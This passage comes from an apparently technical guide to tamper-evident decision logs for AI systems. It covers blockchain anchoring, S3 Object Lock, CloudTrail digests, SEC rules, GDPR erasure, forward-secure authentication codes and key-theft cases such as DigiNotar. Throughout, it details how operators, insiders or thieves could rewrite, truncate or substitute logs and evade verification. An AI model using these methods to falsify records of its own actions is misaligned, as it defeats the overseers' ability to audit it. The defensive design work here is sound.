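The real window can be longer than the interval for two reasons. First, an anchor takes time to become final. If the operator anchors every hour and the Bitcoin transaction takes another three hours to confirm, a verifier who trusts only the blockchain should count four hours, or 14,400 records. Second, batches can take a long time to fill. A recorder that waits for 100 records closes a batch in under two minutes on a busy system, but takes almost 17 hours if a record arrives every ten minutes. Closing the batch at a record limit or a time limit, whichever comes first, prevents the long wait.

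Shorter windows cost more on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the gas, Ethereum's unit for charging for computation, used by each of 100 anchoring transactions on a test network. From this they projected a cost of about $6.89 per anchor on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on a layer-2 chain, which processes transactions more cheaply and settles them on Ethereum in bulk. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 takes 1,000 anchors, which comes to $6,885 on Ethereum or $2.30 on layer 2. At one event a second, batches of ten would shorten the window to ten seconds and multiply both costs by ten.

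A year of hourly anchors would cost roughly $60,000 on Ethereum and $20 on layer 2, assuming an ether price of $2,500 and a gas price 3,000 times higher on Ethereum than on layer 2. The gas use was measured, but the reported 3,000-fold saving comes directly from the assumed difference in gas prices. Many layer-2 chains also rely on a single computer to order transactions. If that computer excludes an operator's anchors, the operator can submit them through Ethereum instead, with some delay.

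Anchoring at fixed intervals may not suit systems where a few actions matter much more than the rest. *AuthGuard-R* suggests that a high-risk robot could anchor after every privileged action, while a low-risk simulation could wait until the end of a mission. The refund firm could anchor immediately after any refund above 1,000 dollars.

### What the Agent Flight Recorder's tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tested what each layer of protection adds. They built five configurations, each with one more layer than the last: a plain text log, structured records, a hash chain, Merkle trees over batches of 100 events, and blockchain anchoring. They tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. They tried editing, deleting and reordering events, and creating a fork, which is a second history that shares its beginning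 with the original. The table gives the share of attempts that verification caught.

| Attack | First two configurations | Hash chain | Merkle batches added | Anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

No configuration raised a false alarm. The hash chain scored 90% because it missed one position in ten, the last event, whose hash no later record contains. That score depends on which positions the researchers chose, so it isn't the probability of catching a tamperer. The same chain would have scored 99.99% if they had tampered at each of the 10,000 positions in turn, and zero if they had tampered only with the last event.

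The Merkle column shows 100% because a changed last event no longer matches the hash that the recorder stored when it sealed the batch. But this configuration keeps no outside copy of its hashes and roots, so an attacker who can edit events and also replace the roots could rebuild the tree over the altered events, and verification would pass. The fork row of the same table confirms this, because a fork is a consistent set of events, hashes and roots, and the Merkle configuration caught no forks.

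The table has no row for a full rewrite. In the editing tests, the simulated attacker did not update the later hashes, so a chain could easily detect the change. The fork test is the closest substitute. The researchers anchored the original history, used a separate recorder to create a second one, and compared the second one's batches with the original anchors. Every batch after the split failed to match. A full rewrite also produces a consistent log that differs from the anchored one, so anchoring should catch it just as reliably, while the unanchored configurations should miss it. This inference from the design is strong because it relies on the same collision argument as *AuthGuard-R*'s proof.

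The test log's size also meant that no unsealed events were exposed to tampering. Its 10,000 events divide exactly into 100 batches, so the recorder had sealed every event before the tampering began. In a running system with the same settings, up to 99 of the newest events would be outside any sealed batch. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that detecting deletions at the end of a log after a break-in requires copies on another machine.

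They also tested no anchor other than a blockchain. They found that only the blockchain configuration let a neutral third party verify the log, but the four configurations they compared it with had no anchor. A timestamping authority or a counterparty's copy would very probably have caught the same forks if the verifier had the original receipts.

### Late anchors and anchors nobody checks

An operator can defeat an anchor by sending it late. Suppose a batch closes at 14:00 and a customer complains at 14:30 about a refund in it. The operator holds back the root, changes the record, recomputes the batch and anchors the result at 16:00. The altered log now matches its anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this among their system's limitations and say that detecting it requires an outside party to monitor whether anchors arrive regularly. A deliberate delay can look like a genuine outage,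 because their recorder keeps accepting events while the blockchain is unavailable.

The remedy is for the operator to publish an anchoring schedule in advance and for someone to notice when an anchor doesn't arrive. A counterparty who expects an email every hour, on the hour, can do this with almost no effort. The operator should also send an anchor when there are no new records. Microsoft's automatic process skips any 30-second interval without transactions, so a gap may mean that the system was quiet or that an anchor was suppressed. When an anchor arrives late, the verifier should assume that anything in the batch could have been rewritten up to the time on the receipt, regardless of the records' own timestamps.

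Perhaps more often, the anchors arrive on time but nobody checks them. Microsoft warns that many customers set up its ledger tables but never run the verification procedure. An anchor reveals tampering only when someone compares it with the log, so a rewritten log can go unnoticed for years even when a receipt stored elsewhere contradicts it.

The comparison is easy to automate. AWS's validation command for CloudTrail starts at the latest digest file, checks its signature and the hashes of the logs it covers, then moves back through the earlier files one at a time. If a file is missing or invalid, the command reports the period it could not validate. For a decision log, the verifier should get the anchors directly from whoever holds them, since an operator that rewrote the log could also supply altered copies of the heads. The verifier should also recompute the hashes from the records. Checking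 a consistency proof between two roots is much quicker, but it does not show that the operator is displaying the records from which those roots were computed.

Recomputing every hash takes as long as the rewrite did, about ten seconds for the 5-gigabyte log, so a daily check is practical for most operators. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, paying people to check: the operator would put down a deposit that anyone could claim by proving that the log had been falsified. Frequent checks matter because a failed comparison shows that the log has changed but not what the original record contained. If the check comes after the last backup has expired, the verifier may know that someone altered a refund in March but have no way to recover the original entry.

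## Preserving the original records in append-only storage

When an anchor shows that a log has changed, you need a copy that the attacker could not overwrite or delete to restore the original records. Write-once storage allows new data to be added and read, but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Vendors and regulators call it WORM, for "write once, read many".

A locked copy does not by itself prove that it is the original. If the refund firm gives an auditor a file and says it came from locked storage, the auditor cannot confirm this from the file alone. The auditor needs to know when the file entered storage, who controlled the lock, and whether the file's head matches an anchor held elsewhere.

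### Who enforces the lock

Early write-once storage relied on physical media. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had optical discs in mind when it adopted its 1997 rule on brokers' electronic records, according to the Federal Register (2022). In 2003 the SEC also accepted systems that combined hardware and software controls, and in 2019 it accepted software alone. A verifier has to find out who administers that software. If the refund firm runs the storage server, its own staff can replace the program that enforces the lock, but if a cloud provider runs it, the firm's staff can do only what the provider's software permits.

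In *Fossilization*, an IBM research report, Hsu and Ong (2004) recommended keeping the enforcing component small and building it in custom hardware or firmware, so that few people would know how to attack it. They also argued that write-once storage on its own "effectively offers no value as far as trust is concerned". An attacker can leave a record intact but remove it from the index that auditors search, or install a filter in the software between the storage and the auditor that changes the record on its way out. This verdict is too harsh for an anchored log, because a verifier who has the anchored head can recognise the original, although they still have to find it.

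### Object locks in Amazon's cloud

Amazon's storage service, S3, stores files as "objects". AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two kinds of protection, a retention period and a legal hold, and a file can have both. A retention period runs in one of two modes.

| Protection | When it ends | Who can end it early |
|---|---|---|
| Retention period in governance mode | On a set date | Anyone with a special bypass permission |
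| Retention period in compliance mode | On a set date | Nobody, not even the account's root user, except by deleting the whole AWS account |
| Legal hold | When someone removes it | Anyone with permission to manage legal holds |

In governance mode, a request to delete a locked file must include an instruction to bypass the lock. Amazon's web console adds this instruction by default, so an administrator with permission to bypass the lock can delete the file as easily as any other. In compliance mode, users can extend the retention period but not shorten it. A legal hold is useful when a lawsuit may outlast the retention period, but it is weak protection on its own if the people under suspicion can remove it.

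AWS also offers a variable retention period for records whose useful life depends on a later event, such as the resolution of a claim. The file stays locked while an "event hold" is on, and the retention period starts when someone releases the hold. With a one-year period, a file whose hold is released on 1 January 2027 stays locked until 1 January 2028. The operator can also set a minimum date so that an early release does not shorten the protection.

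The lock applies to whole files, so the recorder has to write the log as a series of files. A record has no protection until its file reaches the bucket, so longer intervals between files leave records exposed for longer, as longer intervals between anchors do.

The lock also covers only one version of a file. Suppose the firm has locked a file containing the five refunds, and an employee uploads a copy with the amount in record 3 changed from 450 dollars to 45. S3 accepts the upload as a new version under the same name and keeps the locked one. A program that requests the file by name receives the altered version. If the employee sends an ordinary delete request instead, S3 reports success and adds a delete marker, so the file appears to be gone. Only a request to delete the locked version fails. The original survives all three attempts, but a verifier must list every version to find it.

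### CloudTrail's signed digest files

CloudTrail can show who changed a bucket's lock settings, but it does not record what an AI system decided. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that Amazon signs CloudTrail's hourly digests with a different key pair in each region and stores them in the same bucket as the logs, in a separate folder. Someone who can delete the logs may therefore be able to delete the digests too.

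According to AWS, CloudTrail also delivers an empty digest after an hour without activity, so a verifier can tell whether nothing happened that hour or the digest is missing. A recorder that writes a decision log as hourly files can do the same.

The validation command cannot check log files covered by an invalid digest. In a sample report from AWS, the summary shows 22 of 23 digests valid and 63 of 63 log files valid, so an auditor who looked only at the second figure would miss an hour of unchecked logs. The command also ignores any log file that no digest mentions, so it raises no error if someone adds an invented file to the bucket. To check a file, the auditor has to run the detailed report and see whether the file appears in it. The command works only with a live connection to AWS and with files in their original location, so an auditor with a downloaded archive needs other software.

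### What the cloud provider must be trusted for

A verifier who relies on a locked bucket trusts Amazon to enforce the lock, date each version correctly, list every version, report the settings truthfully and return the stored data unchanged. Someone relying on CloudTrail also trusts Amazon to record its customers' API calls honestly and to protect the signing keys. Cohasset Associates assessed Object Lock for use under US securities and futures rules, but the assessment covers the product, not whether a particular customer has turned it on.

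This trust is reasonable in a dispute in which Amazon has no stake, such as one about a shop's refunds, but less so if Amazon is a party. An anchor held by someone else would expose any change that Amazon made or allowed, but it would not help if Amazon lost or withheld the files.

The auditor should read the bucket directly, through a read-only account, because an export passes through the operator's software. AWS requires separate permissions for viewing a file's retention period, its legal hold and the bucket's default settings, so the auditor should ask for all three as well as access to the files.

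### Six failures and their signs

Locked storage preserves whatever the recorder wrote, including false records. Hsu and Ong considered this a minor risk, arguing that a business needs accurate records for its own work and that an employee can seldom predict which record will later be worth changing. Both arguments are weaker for a log of automated decisions. An operator may know in advance which kinds of decision would embarrass it, and can program the recorder to alter them all. The storage would not reveal these changes. It can only show a delay between the time marked on a record and the time the file was created. If a record is marked 14:05 but S3 created the file at 19:30, someone had more than five hours to change it.

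Switching off logging leaves a gap in the digests. When a customer stops CloudTrail or deletes its configuration, AWS delivers a final digest, which can cover the command that stopped the logging. After a restart, the first new digest has empty fields for the previous digest's details. Switching off only the validation feature is easier to miss, because log files keep arriving without digests to cover them. In AWS's example, a customer disables validation from noon on 2 January to noon on 10 January, and the logs from those eight days never receive digests. An outage or a faulty access setting can also cause a gap. CloudTrail tries to redeliver the missing digests afterwards, possibly out of order, so the verifier should rerun the check before treating a gap as tampering.

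AWS suggests using governance mode to test a retention period before locking files in compliance mode, but an operator may never make the switch. A verifier can detect this by looking for "governance" in a file's settings and listing the accounts that have permission to bypass the lock. The verifier has to check each file because its settings override the bucket's default. An operator could show an auditor a bucket with a seven-year compliance default while uploading each file with a one-day governance lock. S3 Inventory lists the settings of many files at once.

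When a retention period expires, the file isn't deleted automatically, but anyone with ordinary deletion rights can remove it. A verifier can detect this risk by checking whether the retention date has passed or falls before the deadline for bringing a claim. The period should cover that deadline and any legal minimum, such as the one in the EU AI Act. Expiry can also help a forger. AWS describes a file that is 15 days into a 30-day lock when someone uploads a new version with a 60-day lock. The old version becomes deletable 15 days later, while the new one stays locked for another 45. If the new version is a forgery and someone deletes the old one, only the forgery remains. The verifier can detect it from its creation date, because S3 received it 15 days after the original.

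Closing the AWS account destroys even files in compliance mode. The verifier would find the bucket gone, but could still tell from anchors held elsewhere that a log had existed and how long it was. Hsu and Ong thought such large-scale destruction unlikely because it is conspicuous and could lead to a presumption of guilt. That risk may not deter a firm that is about to close anyway. A second copy in an account owned by an auditor or business partner would survive.

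An operator can also leave the locked log untouched and show the auditor a different one. If the substitute is in the same bucket, a second version or a delete marker will appear above the locked file. If it is in another bucket, every lock setting may be correct, but the creation dates can reveal the substitution, because a log that supposedly grew over a year would consist of files created in one afternoon. An operator could avoid this by maintaining a false log in parallel from the beginning. The defence is to name the bucket and account in a contract or regulatory filing before any dispute, and to compare the log's head with an anchor. CloudTrail does a similar check by recording each digest's storage location in the digest itself, and AWS's validation command rejects a digest found anywhere else.

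### Why the SEC accepts an alternative

SEC Rule 17a-4 governs the records of US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for themselves or for customers. It used to require them to keep electronic records only in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The SEC amended the rule in 2022 and set 3 May 2023 as the compliance date. A firm may now use write-once storage or keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail. Under the text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the trail must include every modification and deletion, the time of each action and, where applicable, the individual responsible, and must allow the firm to re-create the original record.

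The SEC gave its reasons in the Federal Register. Many firms ran write-once systems solely to satisfy the rule and did their work in other systems that changed constantly. The locked copies were static snapshots and hard to search, so SEC examiners usually asked for records from the working systems. The brokerage LPL Financial called its write-once system expensive to build and maintain. Trade associations wanted the SEC to go further and require only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because that standard sets no testable outcome, whereas an examiner can ask a firm to produce a deleted record in its original form.

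The SEC says that the audit trail gives the same level of protection as write-once storage. This is plausible for mistakes and for changes by ordinary employees, but less plausible when the firm itself is the suspect, because an administrator who controls both the records and the trail could rewrite them together. In the same document, the SEC says that examiners would ask for the write-once copy if they suspected alteration, but a firm that has chosen the audit trail may not have one.

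The rule also requires a firm that uses locked storage to have an audit system that shows who put records in. A company that hosts a broker's records must promise the SEC in writing to permit their examination, or in some cases to assist and not impede it, so examiners can reach the records without going through the broker's own software. However, the audit trail applies only to final records. A broker's daily list of trades may change many times before the day ends, and the firm need not log each change. An operator that adopts this model for AI decisions should therefore define a record as final at the moment of the decision.

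### Erasing personal data without breaking the chain

A customer may have a legal right to have personal data erased, but a locked log is designed to prevent erasure. A system can resolve this conflict by keeping the data itself out of the chain's hash calculation. In *aiAuthZ*, each record's hash covers the previous hash, the sequence number, the decision and a digest of the content. The system stores the encrypted content in separate database columns, and a verifier needs the digest to check the chain but never needs the content. When the retention period ends, the system clears the encrypted content, marks the record as redacted and adds an entry about the redaction to the chain. An operator could misuse this process to erase the content of an awkward record, but the entry would show when that happened, and an auditor could compare the date with the retention schedule.

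*aiAuthZ* calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying the key to encrypted data. Its system has to delete the encrypted data instead, because one master key protects every record. That method doesn't work with files in compliance mode, because nobody can delete anything from them. An operator can instead lock only the digests and keep the content in ordinary storage, or lock the encrypted content and keep its keys in storage that permits deletion. With the second option, destroying a record's key makes its content unreadable, but every hash still matches.

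Each record, or each customer, then needs an independent random key. Bindschaedler and colleagues give every event its own key but derive them all from a master secret, so an auditor can receive the keys to three events without being able to read the rest. Their scheme allows selective disclosure but would not work for erasure, because an operator who deleted one key could recompute it from the master secret. Copies of keys in backups would also defeat erasure.

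The remaining digest can still reveal content that is easy to guess. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, provided the operator destroys that value along with the content or key.

It is unclear whether any of this counts as erasure under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The EDPB, the board of European data protection authorities, says in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) that encryption, keyed hashes and similar techniques are security measures that do not fully guarantee data protection, and warns that data which replaces an identifier may still be personal data. Part of the guidance does not apply to a chain that one organisation creates and controls for itself, as most decision logs are, though the board says its suggested safeguards could help there too. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR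 and blockchain*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May, criticises the board for not explaining when hashing or encryption makes data effectively anonymous, even after a recent ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on a related question.

Encrypted data also becomes riskier the longer it is kept. PPC Land's *European data watchdog issues blockchain processing guidelines* quotes the board's 2025 draft as warning that even perfectly implemented encryption will eventually become outdated if a chain is kept indefinitely. Locking only salted digests avoids this risk, so it is the more cautious choice for personal data. But the lock then doesn't preserve the original content, and an operator could delete it before a dispute. If the firm erases the customer's name and the reason for the 450-dollar refund, the log can still prove that the firm approved a refund, but not whether the reason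 was genuine.

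## When the signing key is stolen or misused

Locked storage preserves all files written to it, whatever their source, so a verifier still relies on the operator's signature to show where they came from. The signature's value as evidence depends on who can use the private key.

### Thieves, insiders and the operator

Suppose the refund firm signs a checkpoint every hour. An outsider who copies its private key can sign on any computer for as long as verifiers accept the key. The thief can sign invented refunds or a rewritten log, with any date. Even without write access to the firm's storage, the thief could give the forged log to a court, and both the forged log and the firm's own log would verify.

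An insider whose account can submit data to the signing service can get false log entries signed without stealing the key. The insider normally loses this access when the firm closes the account, and the service may have kept a record of each request.

The operator can do everything a key thief can, and it doesn't need to break in because it is authorized to use the key. It can also prepare supporting records and choose when to sign. There is no theft to discover, and the operator has no reason to revoke the key.

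### What hardware key storage prevents

If a program signs with an ordinary key file, the key sits in the computer's memory, where an administrator can find it. A hardware security module is a separate device that keeps the private key inside and returns only signatures, so an intruder who controls the recorder for one night can't take the key and use it next month.

A signing device cannot prevent misuse of its key, because it receives only a hash and cannot check whether the log it came from is genuine. An intruder can submit as many hashes as the device will accept while they have access. If the submitting program also supplies the date, the intruder can collect signatures with past or future dates and use them later. The operator can do the same at any time.

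Restricting which accounts can request signatures reduces the number of people who can get a forged checkpoint signed. If the signing device also counts its signatures, an auditor can compare that count with the number of scheduled checkpoints. Hourly checkpoints over 30 days require 720 signatures, so a count of 725 would leave five unexplained. The count would not reveal an insider who had a forged checkpoint signed in place of a genuine one, because the total would still be 720.

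### Forward security and the thief at record 1,000

Forward security limits the damage of a key theft by changing the key regularly and destroying the old one. Someone who steals the current key then cannot forge records authenticated with earlier keys. Ma and Tsudik credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property for audit logs. The first version of Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) dates from 1998, the year Schneier and Kelsey published a similar method. Kelsey later wrote, in a message reproduced in Travis H.'s *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), that at least two other people had apparently developed the idea independently.

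The recorder starts with a secret key k₁ and gives the verifier a copy. It uses kᵢ to compute a message authentication code for record i, calculates the next key as

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ),

and erases kᵢ. The hash function H is one-way, so anyone can go from k₅ to k₆ but nobody can feasibly go back. The verifier, who kept k₁, can calculate every key in turn and check every code.

Bellare and Yee's 1998 design changes the key at regular time intervals, according to *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017), which presents a logging design for small devices. Schneier and Kelsey's design, also from 1998, changes the key after every record. Its authentication code for record i covers the latest value of a hash chain, and therefore the earlier records too.

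Suppose a thief takes over the machine just after the recorder writes record 1,000 and erases k₁₀₀₀. The thief finds k₁₀₀₁ and can calculate every later key from it.

| What the thief tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Write a false record 1,001 | Succeeds, because the thief has k₁₀₀₁ |
| Change record 400 | Fails if the verifier checks every code, because the thief lacks k₄₀₀ |
| Delete records 901 to 1,000 and write a new record 901 | Fails, because the thief lacks k₉₀₁ |
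| Delete records 901 to 1,000 and stop there | Succeeds unless the verifier knows that the log was longer |

If the thief changes record 400 and recomputes the hash chain, the chain values for records 400 to 1,000 all change. The 601 codes stored with those records no longer match, and the thief cannot calculate new ones. But if the takeover happens after the recorder writes record 1,000 and before it erases k₁₀₀₀, the thief can forge that record too.

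Schneier and Kelsey's limit still holds, so the method cannot protect anything written after the takeover. The codes also don't show when the takeover happened. If it came after record 1,000, records 1,001 to 2,000 would verify just as well as the first thousand, so the verifier needs other evidence to date it.

Forward security is therefore most useful for the newest records, which no anchor covers yet. An intruder could rewrite these undetected in a plain chain, but forward-secure codes would reveal any edit. *Accountability of Things* combines anchoring and forward security by having devices send each record's hash and time to an outside notary, along with a value from a forward-secure chain. If someone alters unsent records while the connection is down, the next value will not fit the chain, and the notary notes which records are affected.

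### Why the verifier must check every code

Ma and Tsudik showed that a verifier who saves time by checking only the last authentication code in a hash chain can miss tampering once a thief has the current key. Schneier and Kelsey had written that a correct code on any value in the chain amounts to a code on all the records before it, which suggests that checking the last one is enough.

In the example, the thief could change record 700 and recompute the hash chain up to record 1,000, which requires no key. The old codes would stay in place but no longer match. From record 1,001 onward, the thief can create correct codes over the altered chain. If the log has grown to 1,200 records when an auditor asks for it, the code on record 1,200 will be valid and the log will pass the shortcut check.

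In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the auditor does not hold k₁ and has to ask a trusted server to check the last code. The altered log can therefore mislead auditors until the server receives the full log and checks each code. The server will then find that records 700 to 1,000 all fail. An auditor should ask which codes the verification software recomputes.

### Aggregate signatures against deleted endings

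The thief's best option in the table was to delete the newest records and stop there. Schneier and Kelsey addressed this for finished logs. When the recorder closes a log, it writes a final record and erases the last key, so a thief who later shortens the log cannot create a valid closing record at an earlier position. The trusted server also has a record that the log was opened, so deleting the whole file would be noticed.

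A log still in use has no closing record. Ma and Tsudik protect such a log by combining the signatures on all its records into a single value, called an aggregate. The recorder signs each new record, adds the signature to the aggregate, erases the separate signature and updates the key. Verification succeeds only if the full set of records matches the aggregate.

Nitro, a 2025 system presented in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, uses message authentication codes and a simple way of combining them. If tᵢ is the code for record i, the aggregate is

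Tᵢ = Tᵢ₋₁ ⊕ tᵢ,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same string twice cancels it out. To remove record 1,000, the thief would have to turn T₁₀₀₀ back into T₉₉₉ by cancelling t₁₀₀₀. They cannot calculate that code because the recorder has erased k₁₀₀₀, and nobody stored the code itself. They could discard the aggregate and start another, but it would lack the codes for the records from before the theft.

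However, one damaged record makes the whole check fail without showing where the damage is. Nitro therefore saves a copy of the aggregate from time to time, encrypted so that a thief cannot restore an old one. If it saved a copy every 100 records and someone altered record 640, the copies would match up to record 600, so the auditor could still rely on the first 600 records.

Designers should check which version of these schemes they are adopting. Shepherd and colleagues report that Gunnar Hartung found attacks on two variants of Ma and Tsudik's scheme and on LogFAS, a later alternative. The attacks let someone recover the secret key and forge logs, which Shepherd and colleagues say rules out using the schemes. However, *Provable Security of the Ma-Tsudik Forward-Secure Sequential Aggregate MAC Scheme* (Hirose and Shikata, 2019) proves that a slight variant of the version based on message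 authentication codes is secure under standard assumptions.

The verifier in that version holds a secret key and could use it to forge log entries, so Ma and Tsudik keep two aggregates with different starting keys. The everyday verifier can check one, but only a trusted server can check the other, so a forgery by the verifier would fail the server's check.

### Crashing the machine to hide a deletion

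An aggregate protects the end of a log only if the aggregate itself survives. A thief can delete it along with the key and the newest records, then crash the machine. A genuine crash can also destroy the latest records and leave the current key unreadable, because computers hold recent data in memory before writing it to disk. A verifier who treated every such loss as tampering would accuse many honest operators.

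Erik-Oliver Blass and Guevara Noubir described this crash attack in 2017 and proposed a defence, SLiC, which encrypts the records and shuffles their order so that an intruder can't tell which ones are new. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Li, 2019) considers an insider who can see the log file after every write. This insider could copy the file when it has 900 records, then put the old copy back after record 1,000, delete the key and crash the machine. SLiC does not help, because the insider restores a complete earlier file and doesn't need to know the order of the records.

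A genuine crash at record 900 could have left the machine in the same state. The verifier can use the secret key to confirm that the 900 records are authentic, but no calculation with that key can show whether another 100 once existed. Avizheh and colleagues conclude that a verifier who has only a secret key cannot detect this attack, and that the system must keep some trustworthy information about its latest state.

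Their solution adds a second key and a small protected memory, which the attacker can read and change only after taking over the machine. The first key changes with every record. The second changes at random, on average once every m records, and authenticates the record at which it changes. After a crash, the verifier works out which second keys could have been in the memory for a log of that length. If the log stops at record 900 but the memory holds a key created at record 960, the log probably once continued past record 900. The machine rarely rewrites the second key, so an ordinary crash is unlikely to destroy it, and a missing second key is also suspicious.

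The value of m involves a compromise. Let c be the largest number of records that an ordinary crash can destroy, and ℓ the number that the attacker deletes beyond c. If the attacker leaves the second key alone, the chance of escaping detection is at most

(1 − 1/m)^ℓ × 1 / (⌊c/m⌋ + 1),

where ⌊c/m⌋ is c/m rounded down. With c = 20 and ℓ = 50, the limit is about 0.2% for m = 10 but about 60% for m = 100. Small values of m catch more attackers, but they also make it more likely that a genuine crash destroys the second key. Avizheh and colleagues suggest using several slow keys that change at different rates.

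They also mention storing the latest state on a blockchain, but note that this would need very frequent updates. An ordinary anchor gives partial protection. If a customer holds a checkpoint for 1,000 records, the operator can't cut the log to 900 and claim that a crash stopped it there.

### The measured cost in Nitro

Forward-secure codes take processing time, and an overloaded recorder may drop records. Nitro's developers measured both effects while logging programs' requests to the Linux operating system. An intruder's actions appear in this log shortly before the intruder gains full control. The recorder must therefore compute each code and replace the key immediately, or the intruder could erase the evidence of the break-in.

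The developers ran seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server, on virtual machines with 36 processor cores, and repeated each test 30 times. The table shows the range of average losses across the tests.

| System | Codes on the records | Share of log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2, an earlier secure logger | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit, a fast ordinary logger | No | 0% to 4.9% |
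| eAudit with Nitro's codes added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

Adding the codes to an existing fast logger caused heavy losses, but using them in Nitro did not. Nitro gives each processor core its own key, so cores don't have to wait for one another, and uses a more compact record format. In the mail-server test, its average record took 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger. Its processing overhead was similar to eAudit's or lower. Its developers report a 10- to 25-fold improvement over QuickLog2 in the stress tests and a 2- to 10-fold improvement with everyday programs.

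Giving each core its own key means more secret data could leak. Nitro keeps 32 bytes of key material for each core, or about 1.2 kilobytes on this machine. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, computed its keys in advance and held about 3.2 megabytes of them.

Most decision logs have a much lighter load than these tests. A system that approves one refund a second can easily compute a hash and a code for each, so speed is a poor reason to leave out forward security. Developers of busier systems should test for lost records as well as delay.

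### An operator who kept the first key

All these schemes depend on the recorder erasing its old keys, and an operator that intends to cheat will not erase them. Suppose the refund firm saves a copy of k₁ before the first record. A year later, it can change record 3, apply H repeatedly to regenerate every key, and compute new codes and a new aggregate for the whole log. The verifier makes the same calculation from the same starting key, so every result will match.

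The firm can't prove that it erased k₁, because a copy might exist anywhere. Having the verifier create the key doesn't solve the problem if the verifier installs it on a machine that the firm controls. Public-key versions let outsiders check the log without a secret, but the firm could keep the first private key just as easily. Kelsey acknowledged in his 2006 message that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

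*EmLog* keeps its root key in a protected part of the processor that the device's ordinary software cannot read. It derives intermediate keys from the root, each covering a fixed number of blocks of records, so a leaked intermediate key exposes only those blocks. Anyone who obtains the root key can still create and alter valid blocks. An operator that cannot read the root key cannot copy it, but the verifier needs evidence that the key is in such hardware and that the right software controls it. Remote attestation is meant to provide that evidence. Without it, the verifier needs an anchor from before the log was rewritten.

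### Changing keys and withdrawing them

Rotation means replacing the signing key on a schedule. If the refund firm uses a new key each month and destroys the old private key, someone who steals the June key cannot sign with the May key. This is a coarse form of forward security. The firm has to keep publishing the old public keys and state when each was in use, so that verifiers can check old records and reject a record dated in May but signed with the June key. A thief could still use the June key to sign a record on 20 June and backdate it to 2 June.

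Revoking a key means announcing that verifiers should no longer trust it. The revocation has to cover the key itself as well as any certificate that names its owner. Sleevi (2020), in *Let's Encrypt*, reported that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt had revoked two website certificates because their private key was compromised, then issued two more for the same key. The new certificates were still valid more than 24 hours later, longer than industry rules allow. The operator of a decision log could make the same mistake by renewing a certificate without generating a new key.

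Rejecting everything a revoked key ever signed would also discard years of genuine records. To keep them, a verifier must decide which signatures were made before the theft. It cannot rely on the signer's own dates, so the time must come from an outside party that received the signature or a hash covering it. Figuera uses this rule in Sello, which judges receipts by when a public log accepted them.

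Suppose someone steals the refund firm's key at 19:00 on 2 June, and the firm discovers the theft at 16:00 the next day.

| Checkpoint | Date written by the signer | Time on the outside receipt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from before the theft | 2 June, 18:00 | 2 June, 18:01 | Accept |
| Forged and backdated | 1 June, 09:00 | 3 June, 02:10 | Reject |
| Genuine, from after the theft | 2 June, 20:00 | 2 June, 20:01 | Reject unless other evidence supports it |
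| Genuine, but never sent outside | 1 June, 12:00 | None | Reject unless other evidence supports it |

The cut-off should be the earliest time the theft could have happened. If the firm used the time of discovery instead, verifiers would accept anything the thief had signed and anchored in the 21 hours before discovery. With the earlier cut-off, verifiers will also reject some genuine records, but the firm may be able to confirm those from locked storage or a business partner's files.

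The operator should not choose the cut-off alone, because it might invent a theft to disown an embarrassing record. The outside receipts limit this, since every checkpoint anchored before the claimed theft can still be used as evidence against the operator. A verifier should ask for evidence of the break-in and its date, especially if the disputed record falls just after the cut-off.

### DigiNotar and the certificates nobody could list

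The security firm Fox-IT investigated the 2011 intrusion at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority (a company that issues website certificates). It published an interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), and wrote a final report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), for the Dutch interior ministry.

An intruder compromised all the certificate servers at DigiNotar, a certificate authority, according to a summary of the final report in iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. Investigators found 531 false certificates. Attackers used one, issued for Google, to impersonate Google's sites to users in Iran, and the victims connected from 298,140 internet addresses. An intruder who controls a certificate authority's servers can make them sign false certificates without copying the key, so keeping the key in hardware would not prevent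 this kind of attack.

*Operation Black Tulip*, a commentary by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, says the attack seems to have begun in mid-June and that the false certificates were in use for almost two months. It criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities. During that delay, nobody outside the company had a reason to stop trusting its signatures.

The 531 certificates were only the ones investigators detected. De Tomas Colatin writes in *DigiNotar (2011)* that many of the false certificates were impossible to identify, so all the company's certificates were blacklisted, including those of honest customers. The Dutch government withdrew its trust, and DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011. If an AI operator has no outside record of what its key has signed, verifiers would similarly have to reject its whole decision log after a theft or risk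 accepting forgeries.

### The stolen key of DigiCert's CT2 log

The certificate authority DigiCert ran CT2, a public log that issued a signed timestamp for each certificate it accepted, as a promise to add the certificate to the log. On 3 May 2020, Jeremy Rowley of DigiCert announced in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that attackers had compromised the key used to sign these timestamps. He wrote that the compromise happened at 7 pm the previous evening, through a flaw in Salt, a program for managing servers. DigiCert switched the log to read-only. Its other logs ran on separate infrastructure and were unaffected.

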